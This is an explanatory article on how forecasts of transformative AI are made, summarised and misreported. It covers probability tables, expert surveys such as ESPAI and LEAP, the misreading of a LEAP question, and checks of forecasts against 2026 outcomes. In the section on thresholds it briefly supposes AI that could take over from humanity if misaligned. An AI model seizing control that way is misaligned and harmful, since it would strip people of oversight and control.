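# Communicating uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive and what it will do

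## Why the future of AI is hard to discuss clearly in public

Company heads, academics, professional forecasters and critics of the industry all make forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform society, and these forecasts differ by decades. Most people encounter the subject through the statements that AI could transform the world within a few years and that it will more likely take longer. One person can believe both, since an event can be possible soon but more likely later. However, the statements sound like the positions of two camps, one of which must be wrong.

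In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), an essay about planning without knowing when transformative AI will arrive, the philosopher Toby Ord attributes much of the public disagreement over timing to people describing different parts of the same range of possibilities. People who fear a catastrophe and people who promote the technology both talk about the near dates, because a transformation within a few years would matter enormously even if it is unlikely. More conservative commentators talk about the later dates because those are more likely.

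### Timelines and the numbers that summarise them

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, but writers disagree about where the threshold lies. Ord's examples of possible thresholds include AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. This term also has competing definitions, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the speaker defines it.

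An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated milestone. Properly it is a spread of probability over years, though the public usually gets a single year. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster spreads her probability for transformative AI as in this invented example:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% |
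| 2030 | 9% | 29% |
| 2031 | 7% | 36% |
| 2032 | 6% | 42% |
| 2033 | 4% | 46% |
| 2034 | 4% | 50% |
| 2035–2044 | 22% | 72% |
| 2045–2064 | 18% | 90% |
| After 2064, or never | 10% | 100% |

The forecaster's mode, the single most likely year, is 2029, but she gives it only a 10% chance and thinks it 80% likely that 2029 will end without transformative AI. Her median, the year by which she thinks transformative AI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2034. Her 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2064, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one or none. Her forecast has no average date because she thinks transformative AI might never arrive.

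Both opening statements follow from the table. There is a 29% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030, which is more than enough to justify "could", and a 71% chance that it takes longer. A journalist could also truthfully report that the forecaster's most likely year is 2029, that she gives even odds by 2034, or that she thinks the wait could well exceed twenty years. Readers would think these three reports described different people's forecasts.

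Real forecasts often have this lopsided shape, with an early hump and a long tail. Ord's median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In a later interview with Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he kept the 2038 estimate and would not rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

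### When people cannot agree on the table

The forecaster in the example is one person, willing to put a number on everything. People who have to decide together about AI are worse off, because each may bring a different table and no evidence at hand will settle which is right. The usual name for their position is deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy for the research institute RAND, define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

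1. which conceptual models describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to each other;
2. which probabilities to put on the key variables in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

AI presents all three problems. The first is that people have different models of how AI will change the world. In one, a system that can improve itself designs a better successor, which designs a better one again, and the world outside the laboratory changes within months. In another, the gains stay inside the data centre for years. Ord told Wiblin that even an extraordinarily intelligent system might resemble an exceptionally bright university graduate, and that it could take anything from six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. Because this disagreement is about the mechanism, better data on chips or test scores may not narrow it.

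Even people who shared a model would disagree about the probabilities, because there is no record of earlier transitions from which to estimate them. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord gives these as examples of short and long timelines among well-informed people.

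Values, the last part of the definition, get the least attention in arguments about dates, but two people could agree on every date and probability and still disagree about whether to hurry AI development. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an "eternal 1991", a world in which liberal democracy has permanently prevailed over authoritarianism. Not everyone wants that future, or wants AI companies to bring it about. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) cites research in which people outside the technical community, particularly in the global South, put more weight on precaution, fair distribution and local governance.

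### No agreed class of past cases

Forecasters usually begin with similar cases. To guess how late a new railway line will open, for example, they look at how late other lines opened. With transformative AI, it is unclear which cases are similar. Someone who compares it to software products expects adoption to take a few years, while someone who compares it to electricity expects decades. Anyone who takes the phrase "on the scale of the industrial revolution" literally has very few cases to work from. Lempert and colleagues make the general point that forces quite unlike today's may dominate the long-term future, and that present experience makes these forces hard to imagine.

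Experts have underestimated technological progress before. Lempert and colleagues' list of embarrassing predictions includes the famous declarations that humans would never fly and the Club of Rome's study *Limits to Growth*. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online essay that urges a quick response to AI, gives a recent example. Superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July of that year.

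Still, a new technology can be partly predictable. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) compares the automobile in 1908 with the electric car in 1990. Both were new in some sense, but people could foresee far more in 1990, after most of a century of motoring. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, similarly distinguishes novel technologies from novel mechanisms of harm. A new industrial process may still pollute through materials and energy flows that chemists understand well.

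Some aspects of AI are easier to predict than others. The electricity demand of a data centre is an ordinary engineering question. The effects of a general capability that anyone can turn to new purposes are harder to predict, and they closely match the article's list of hard cases: newly identified causes of risk, risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond, and technological capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. A speaker who says that "nobody can predict AI" overlooks the aspects that can be predicted.

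### Milestones that blur as they come near

Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers walk into. From the valley they see a mountain rising through cloud and talk about what it will be like to be inside it or above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze and can't tell whether they are in the cloud yet. Visibility falls metre by metre, and at some point it begins to improve. No single step takes them into or out of the cloud, yet they are certainly inside it at one time and above it later. The idea of the cloud is most useful while they are planning the route, because it makes them bring ropes, and least useful once they are in the haze.

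In this comparison, AGI is the cloud, and superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, is the clear air above it. Ord thought in 2026 that it was already becoming unclear whether AI had reached AGI. An article in *Nature* that February argued that existing frontier AI should count as AGI. Ord would set a somewhat higher standard but accepts that the matter is debatable.

An AI milestone can become harder to judge just when people most want to know whether it has been reached. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the word AGI in her newsletter *Rising Tide* (2025) because experts use it in such different ways. She prefers "human-level AI" because it is openly vague and makes people ask "human-level at what?" Her choice is honest, but forecasts that use such a vague term can't be checked later.

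Forecasts are also hard to compare when they refer to different milestones. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's 2045 forecast is for the full automation of remote work. A good part of the gap between them is real disagreement about pace, but some of it comes from the difference in milestones, since a system could outthink nearly everyone before firms had handed over every remote job. 2026 is now nearly over, and anyone judging Amodei's forecast first has to decide what "almost all things" covers.

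### Promises that change their own odds

A technology forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts. If investors believe a forecast that AGI is five years away, they fund chips and laboratories, able people change careers to work on AI, and AGI may well arrive sooner than if everyone had ignored the forecast.

Sociologists study this in a field called the sociology of expectations, which treats promises as tools for raising money and winning allies. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) introduced a collection of research in the field. In Barkett's summary of their position, promising a technology brings it investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. The researchers study what a prediction does for people when they make it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of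 Expectations*, describe this approach as moving from "looking into the future to looking at the future".

*Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004), an earlier paper by two of the 2006 group, describes two patterns that expectations can follow. In the promise-requirement cycle, people accept a vague picture of a possible world and turn it into requirements, meaning particular functions that somebody now has to build. The requirements justify a protected space, with funding and a research project, and the results lead to a revised promise. After several rounds the gap between the promise and the actual work may shrink, but not always. In the hype-disappointment cycle, expectations grow until they suddenly stop motivating people, and later they may grow again in nearly the same form.

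Xenotransplantation, transplanting animal organs and tissues into humans, is one of the documented cases. Brown and Michael studied the field using at least two decades of written sources, interviews with researchers, surgeons and policy specialists, and focus groups with members of the public. Supporters had presented animals as a convenient supply of donor tissue. Debate then came to center on two opposing risks. The donor animal may be so unlike the patient that the patient's body rejects the organ, or similar enough for an animal disease to cross over. Brown and Michael found such swings between revolutionary hope and despair common in the life sciences. They also noticed that people use the memory of old promises to argue for new ones, so a failed forecast can remain part of the discussion.

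A warning can also make the disaster it predicts less likely by persuading people to take precautions. If the disaster then does not happen, critics may call the warning false. Anyone who grades forecasts of harm has to ask what people did after hearing them.

### Forecasters with a stake

Many of the people who know most about AI also sell it, invest in it, or depend on public concern about it for their funding. Barkett examined two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. One runs to about a thousand words and the other to about ten thousand, and the tone is very different. Barkett nevertheless found the same four moves in both:

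- the writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies;
- the arrival of AGI appears as the next step in a history that was always heading there;
- the writer concedes real risks, inside a frame that stays optimistic;
- the writer's company turns out to be central to the good future, without appearing as a business.

Two essays are a small sample, and a close reading of them cannot show whether readers were persuaded, as Barkett acknowledges. But it does give listeners a reason to check whether a company head's description of a risk changes any of their conclusions.

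In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" to describe promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product either appears or does not, but nobody can test these promises now, so attention and investment can continue for years. Because the promises have no fixed application, they appeal to many kinds of investor at once and can shift to a new goal after a disappointment, whereas a promise about something as narrow as insulin can plainly fail.

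This fits some claims about AGI much better than others. It fits Amodei's poorly, because he named specific years in the near future rather than placing AGI in a distant one. Belsunces Gonçalves also says AGI lacks clear technical feasibility, but that premise was weaker by February 2026, when writers in *Nature* argued that AGI had already arrived. A forecaster's stake in a forecast is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. People who are selling something are sometimes the best informed about it.

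### Evidence that comes late

Waiting for scientific consensus can delay discussion of a correct argument by decades. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) notes that his argument was speculative at the time but right. She says something like a scientific consensus took about eighty years to form, and the UN climate panel's first report came ninety-four years after the estimate.

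AI's rapid progress shortens the time researchers have to study it without making their research much faster. In 2025 the research organisation METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced open-source programmers slightly slower. When METR turned to tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they did not want to be assigned to work without AI. A trial that loses the people and tasks AI helps most cannot measure how much AI helps. For a while, the best available experiment therefore covered tools that programmers had already replaced.

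Cotra defends the slow standards of science and does not think governments should act on speculation just because it sounds clever. She suspects that loosening those standards would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI rules. But she also thinks the standards could be fatal in the case of AI, because the field changes faster than anyone can form a solid understanding of it. She hopes scientists will reach agreement faster as the technology speeds up, since each new model gives them more to test.

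David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of the underlying problem, known as the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid harm from a technology, people must know that the harm is coming while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the automobile, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect on the air. Later the effects were obvious, but roads, fuel supply and whole industries depended on the car as it was, so changing one thing meant changing many others.

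Collingridge thought it was hopeless to rely on better prediction, and instead advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct and to keep other options open. Croy objected that keeping decisions correctable costs money, and developers can't decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring exhaust fumes. Some prediction is therefore unavoidable, but Croy argued that it comes in degrees, and that our knowledge of most technologies lies somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. This is a modest argument for publishing AI timelines even when they are wide, since a rough range of dates can still help people decide how much to spend on flexibility.

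Civil nuclear power is a test of Collingridge's dilemma, because he saw it as the strongest case. In the 1970s, many people thought the risks of reactors were beyond ordinary management. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares those fears with the later record. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 is projected to cause no deaths. Projected radiation deaths from Fukushima in 2011 round to zero, though the evacuation killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident in 1986, and projections add about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

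So the experts who expected cataclysm were too pessimistic, but it doesn't follow that they should have kept quiet. The same article attributes the safety record to layers of redundant protection, a small number of sites run by technically competent operators, and near-universal agreement that reactors needed strict control. The early fears plausibly helped to produce that agreement, and we can't know what would have happened without them. People who cite nuclear power as proof that warnings about AI are overblown, or that warnings work, are claiming more than the case can support.

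### How "long" timelines became short

For most of the history of AI, only specialists needed to care about its future. Toner recalls that people with "short" timelines used to say very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and that work should begin because preparation could take that long. People with "long" timelines answered that they saw no sign it would arrive in the next 30 years or so, and that attention belonged on present problems such as bias and surveillance. As late as 2016, one author wrote 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

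By April 2025, when Toner published *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, many sceptics of short timelines were predicting advanced AI in 10 or 20 years, roughly what alarmists used to predict. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this was true only of people in technology circles. The reader reported that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader said the physicists may not have known about the latest AI, or the technologists may not have known how hard physics is.

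The objection limits Toner's claim to people who follow AI closely. It also shows how far apart two groups of educated people could be on a question that affects both. Erdil's median of 2045 now counts as a long timeline, and a child who started school in 2026 will be about 24 then. Parents, teachers and governments are already making decisions for that child, and most of them have heard about AI timelines only as a single date, if at all.

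## Finding out what forecasters expect and how well they have done

Most of those single dates come from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels of forecasters, prediction websites, mathematical models or the heads of AI companies. Both the questions and the people answering them differ between sources, so anyone who quotes a date without knowing where it came from can misreport it by decades.

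### Where the dates come from

The fullest record of researchers' views is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organisers of the 2023 wave wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They paid participants, and the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. Each question went to a random fraction of the respondents, so the survey could cover more subjects and use several wordings of the same question.

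The survey was answered by 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited. That response rate is slightly better than usual for a survey with so many invitations, but it leaves room for bias. The one clear bias affecting dates would make the published dates slightly too late, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than others and were less likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, calls the answers rough estimates, but defends collecting them on the grounds that governments already rely on guesses about AI whenever they decide to speed it up or regulate it.

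The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a standing panel called LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Every month, the institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Because many of the same people answer again, the institute can see who has changed their mind. Many questions are about things anyone can check later, such as a test score at the end of a given year.

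Prediction websites such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who wants to enter one. In a review for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Their forecasts respond to news faster than annual surveys do, and Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions. But a site has to specify exactly what will count as AGI, and definitions that can be checked tend to be narrow, so AI can meet them sooner.

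Some analysts calculate a date for transformative AI from trends. Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median date of around 2050. Analysts who later put newer data into such models got dates around 2030. This approach has the great merit of making all its assumptions visible, but estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in them can move the forecast by decades. METR tracks a simpler trend, the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. Between 2019 and 2025, the length at which AI succeeded half the time doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend into the 2030s assumes that the rate of growth will not change.

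In the statements that Murphy and colleagues compared with their panel's answers, company heads gave the earliest dates for human-level AI, between 2026 and 2029. Sarma and colleagues say it is circular to treat the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry spends each year as independent evidence that these leaders are right, as people sometimes do, because the firms that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears that a rival will build human-level AI first, whatever date its managers expect.

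Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that people call the arrival of AGI. First, a system with the necessary ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, ordinary firms and households use it widely. Later still, it measurably changes jobs, productivity or security. AI researchers usually forecast the first event, while economists usually forecast the economic changes in the third. If one person predicts AGI by 2030 and another predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, both can be right. When American factories adopted electric power, the gains in productivity came two to four decades later.

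Researchers have been answering questions like these for some time. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 and got even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. Their result and the main later ones look like this:

| Source | When people answered | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
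| ESPAI | 2016 | Machines better at all tasks | 2061 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | Machines better at all tasks | 2060 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | Machines better at all tasks | 2047 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | Machines better at all occupations | 2116 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | The site's own AGI criteria | About 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The panel's AGI definition | 2050, if before 2100 |

Sceptics of such surveys say that experts put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Sarma and colleagues mention this pattern but warn that it rests on limited data. The LEAP date, 24 years ahead, falls within that range, while the Metaculus date is about seven years ahead.

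### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

The widest gap in the table is between two answers from the same survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

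The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations exceeded sixty years in all three waves up to 2023, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point to two differences in what respondents saw before answering. Those who received the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who received the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest job may make people think of obstacles they would overlook when asked about "every task". Whatever the cause, the researchers surveyed cannot have held firm views about both dates. Their median for occupations also fell by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 waves, from 2164 to 2116.

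A subtler effect comes from what respondents have to fill in. Half of them received a list of probabilities and supplied years: in how many years will there be a 50% chance of this? The other half received a list of years and supplied probabilities: how likely is this within 20 years? A person with a settled view would describe the same curve either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, gives the median raw answers for the tasks milestone:

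| Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

The chance reaches 50% after 20 years in one column and 40 in the other. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and averaged them, the figures were 17 and 34 years, still a ratio of two to one. The same thing happened in 2016 and 2022. The mismatch is larger for occupations. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance 70 years away, while those who gave probabilities put the chance within 50 years at only 10%.

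The published year of 2047 combines both groups' answers, and it's quite possible that no researcher gave that year. Each respondent supplied three points. The analysts drew a smooth curve through or near them, averaged everyone's curves, and took the year when the average crossed 50%. The result depends on how they average. Suppose that two researchers give chances of 1% and 10% for some year. Their average is 5.5%. If the more sceptical one says 0.1% instead, a tenfold drop, the average falls only to 5.05%. With another standard method, the geometric mean of the odds, the combined chance would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. Neither method is plainly correct, because the sceptic may be well informed or overconfident.

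Adamczewski preferred to take the median curve and pool the answers on tasks and occupations, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The same answers can therefore yield a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, and Adamczewski found that reports of the survey used the tasks figure far more often than the occupations figure. None of these dates shows how much the researchers disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60%.

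These results are now out of date, since the respondents answered in October 2023. AI Impacts published the next wave in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that includes "sooner than we thought", but its respondents had answered in December 2024. A news story in autumn 2026 about what AI researchers "now" expect would have described what they expected 21 months earlier.

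Definitions can also change as people pass them on. In one passage of their review, Sarma and colleagues describe ESPAI's tasks milestone as machines able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The actual milestone is much harder to meet because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the review's own summary gives this stricter version. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of the text and people checked it. The mistake still got through, which is a good reason to look up the original question even when the intermediary is careful.

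### A 2050 median that does not mean even odds by 2050

The panel's latest timeline forecasts come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here meant a commercially available system that met two conditions:

- in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten colleagues, by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
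- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The median expert put the probability at 80%. On that assumption, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the probability at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

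The supposition is easy to lose in a headline. The 2050 median covers only the futures in which AGI arrives this century, and experts gave those futures an 80% chance. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply by 0.8:

| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional figure reaches 62.5%, which a straight line between the known points puts in about 2057 or 2058. These estimates are approximate because they come from multiplying medians from two separate questions, but they are closer to what the panel said than "experts expect AGI by 2050".

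A footnote in the institute's post could also mislead readers. It describes the AGI question as being about a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a journalist who copied the footnote would attach the experts' date to the wrong milestone.

### How a share of votes became a "23% chance"

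The institute defines AGI by what a panel will agree on, so that the question will have a definite answer and the institute can score the forecasters. But this definition caused a serious misreading of LEAP's first results.

In the 2025 survey, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. According to the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the experts had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best match for what had happened.

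Yarrow Bouchard (2025) raised the problem on 20 November, ten days after the report came out, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard compared it to an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, not necessarily 55%.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal took up the argument and worked out how large the difference could be. The calculation begins with a simpler question that lies between the two: how likely is the panel, as a body, to choose "rapid"? Imagine an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so. If progress is not rapid, she thinks there is still a 20% chance that the panel will call it rapid. Her answer has two parts:

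- progress is rapid and the panel says so: 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.207;
- progress is not rapid but the panel says it is: 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.154.

They add up to 0.361, so she should answer 36%, though she believes 23%. There would be a gap even if the panel did not lean toward "rapid". If she thinks it will be wrong 10% of the time in either direction, she should answer 28%, because when an event is unlikely, there are many more chances to announce it wrongly than to miss it.

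The same arithmetic can recover an expert's belief in rapid progress from her answer. If an expert with the same 90% and 20% assumptions had answered 23%, she would have thought rapid progress only about 4% likely, because 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.20 is roughly 0.23.

Panellists were actually asked to predict the share of votes, which adds a further complication. Suppose our expert expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. Her best answer depends on how the institute will score her. If the penalty is the square of her error, she should give the weighted average, which is again 36%. If the penalty is the size of her error, she should give 20%, the share she thinks more likely. The institute used squared errors, as titotal reports, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at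 least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Nobody can now tell how many respondents gave their own probability of rapid progress, how many gave the panel's likely verdict and how many predicted a share of votes.

By 2 December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the design, arguing that a plain question about whether progress will be rapid can never be scored because people in 2030 may disagree about the answer. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a panellist who will call any future "rapid" can still usefully forecast his colleagues' answers. He also argued that the error had no large effect on the report, whose five main findings each had several pieces of supporting evidence.

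Those are reasonable points about the report as a whole, and titotal accepts that the mistake does not undermine the rest. But the question was one of only a few about AI progress in general, so it was one of the most likely to be quoted. In a December 2025 blog post, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the uncorrected version as evidence that experts expect much less than company leaders do, telling readers that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance". To fix this, titotal proposes asking panellists directly how likely rapid progress is, and adding a separate question that can be scored.

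The correction does not address Bouchard's earlier objection. The slow scenario, the lowest option, already included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could handle about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Respondents who expected much less progress had no option for that view, and calling this scenario "slow" may have pushed everyone's answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower futures too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The disagreement was partly about what AI could already do in 2025.

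### Eighteen months of forecasts against outcomes

Survey design matters less if the forecasts turn out to be accurate, and some can now be checked against results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of outcomes. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. As a member of the LEAP panel, he had predicted faster progress than most, but he still underestimated it on the main tests.

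| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
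| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The software forecast of METR's time horizon was out of date before the survey closed. When panellists began answering on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he still thought that was about right.

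The largest error was in mathematics. The 2054 date comes from the ESPAI wave of December 2024, in which respondents considered problems like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. In September 2026, the month AI Impacts published the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a gap between solving hard problems whose solutions somebody already knows and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such a result, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

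Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread how scores on such tests grow. If scores are doubling, a small rise from 2% to 4% is followed by 8%, 16% and 32%, so someone who expects another two points will soon guess far too low.

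Todd's review finds that company leaders predicted fairly well, though he thinks they were a little too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September 2026 the site had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. The four included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site is anonymous and picks the most attention-grabbing claims, and five cases are too few to prove much. Part of the disagreement is about method, since the site counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as close to a success.

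Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he has argued since March 2025 that AGI may come by 2030, so a sceptic might have picked a different set. But he includes his own failures, and the outcomes are figures that others can check. He also found an error in the other direction, since his forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed company executives for *Firm Data on AI* and found that more than 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which draws on answers from November 2025 to January 2026, reports that about 90% saw no effect on employment. Executives expected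 AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%.

So the record contains a large underestimate of what AI can do and a fairly accurate forecast of how little this would change the economy at first. A communicator who mentions only one of these will mislead people.

### Scoring a forecast that was neither right nor wrong

A forecast of 30% is not proved wrong if the event happens, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Researchers therefore score each forecast by how far it was from the outcome. The most common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

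One of LEAP's questions in 2025 was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The more optimistic quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the more sceptical quarter at 30%. If the September solution counts as a yes, the penalties are:

- for 81%: (1 − 0.81)² = 0.036;
- for 30%: (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49.

Had 2040 passed without a solution, the penalties would have been 0.81² = 0.656 and 0.30² = 0.09, so the optimists were risking more.

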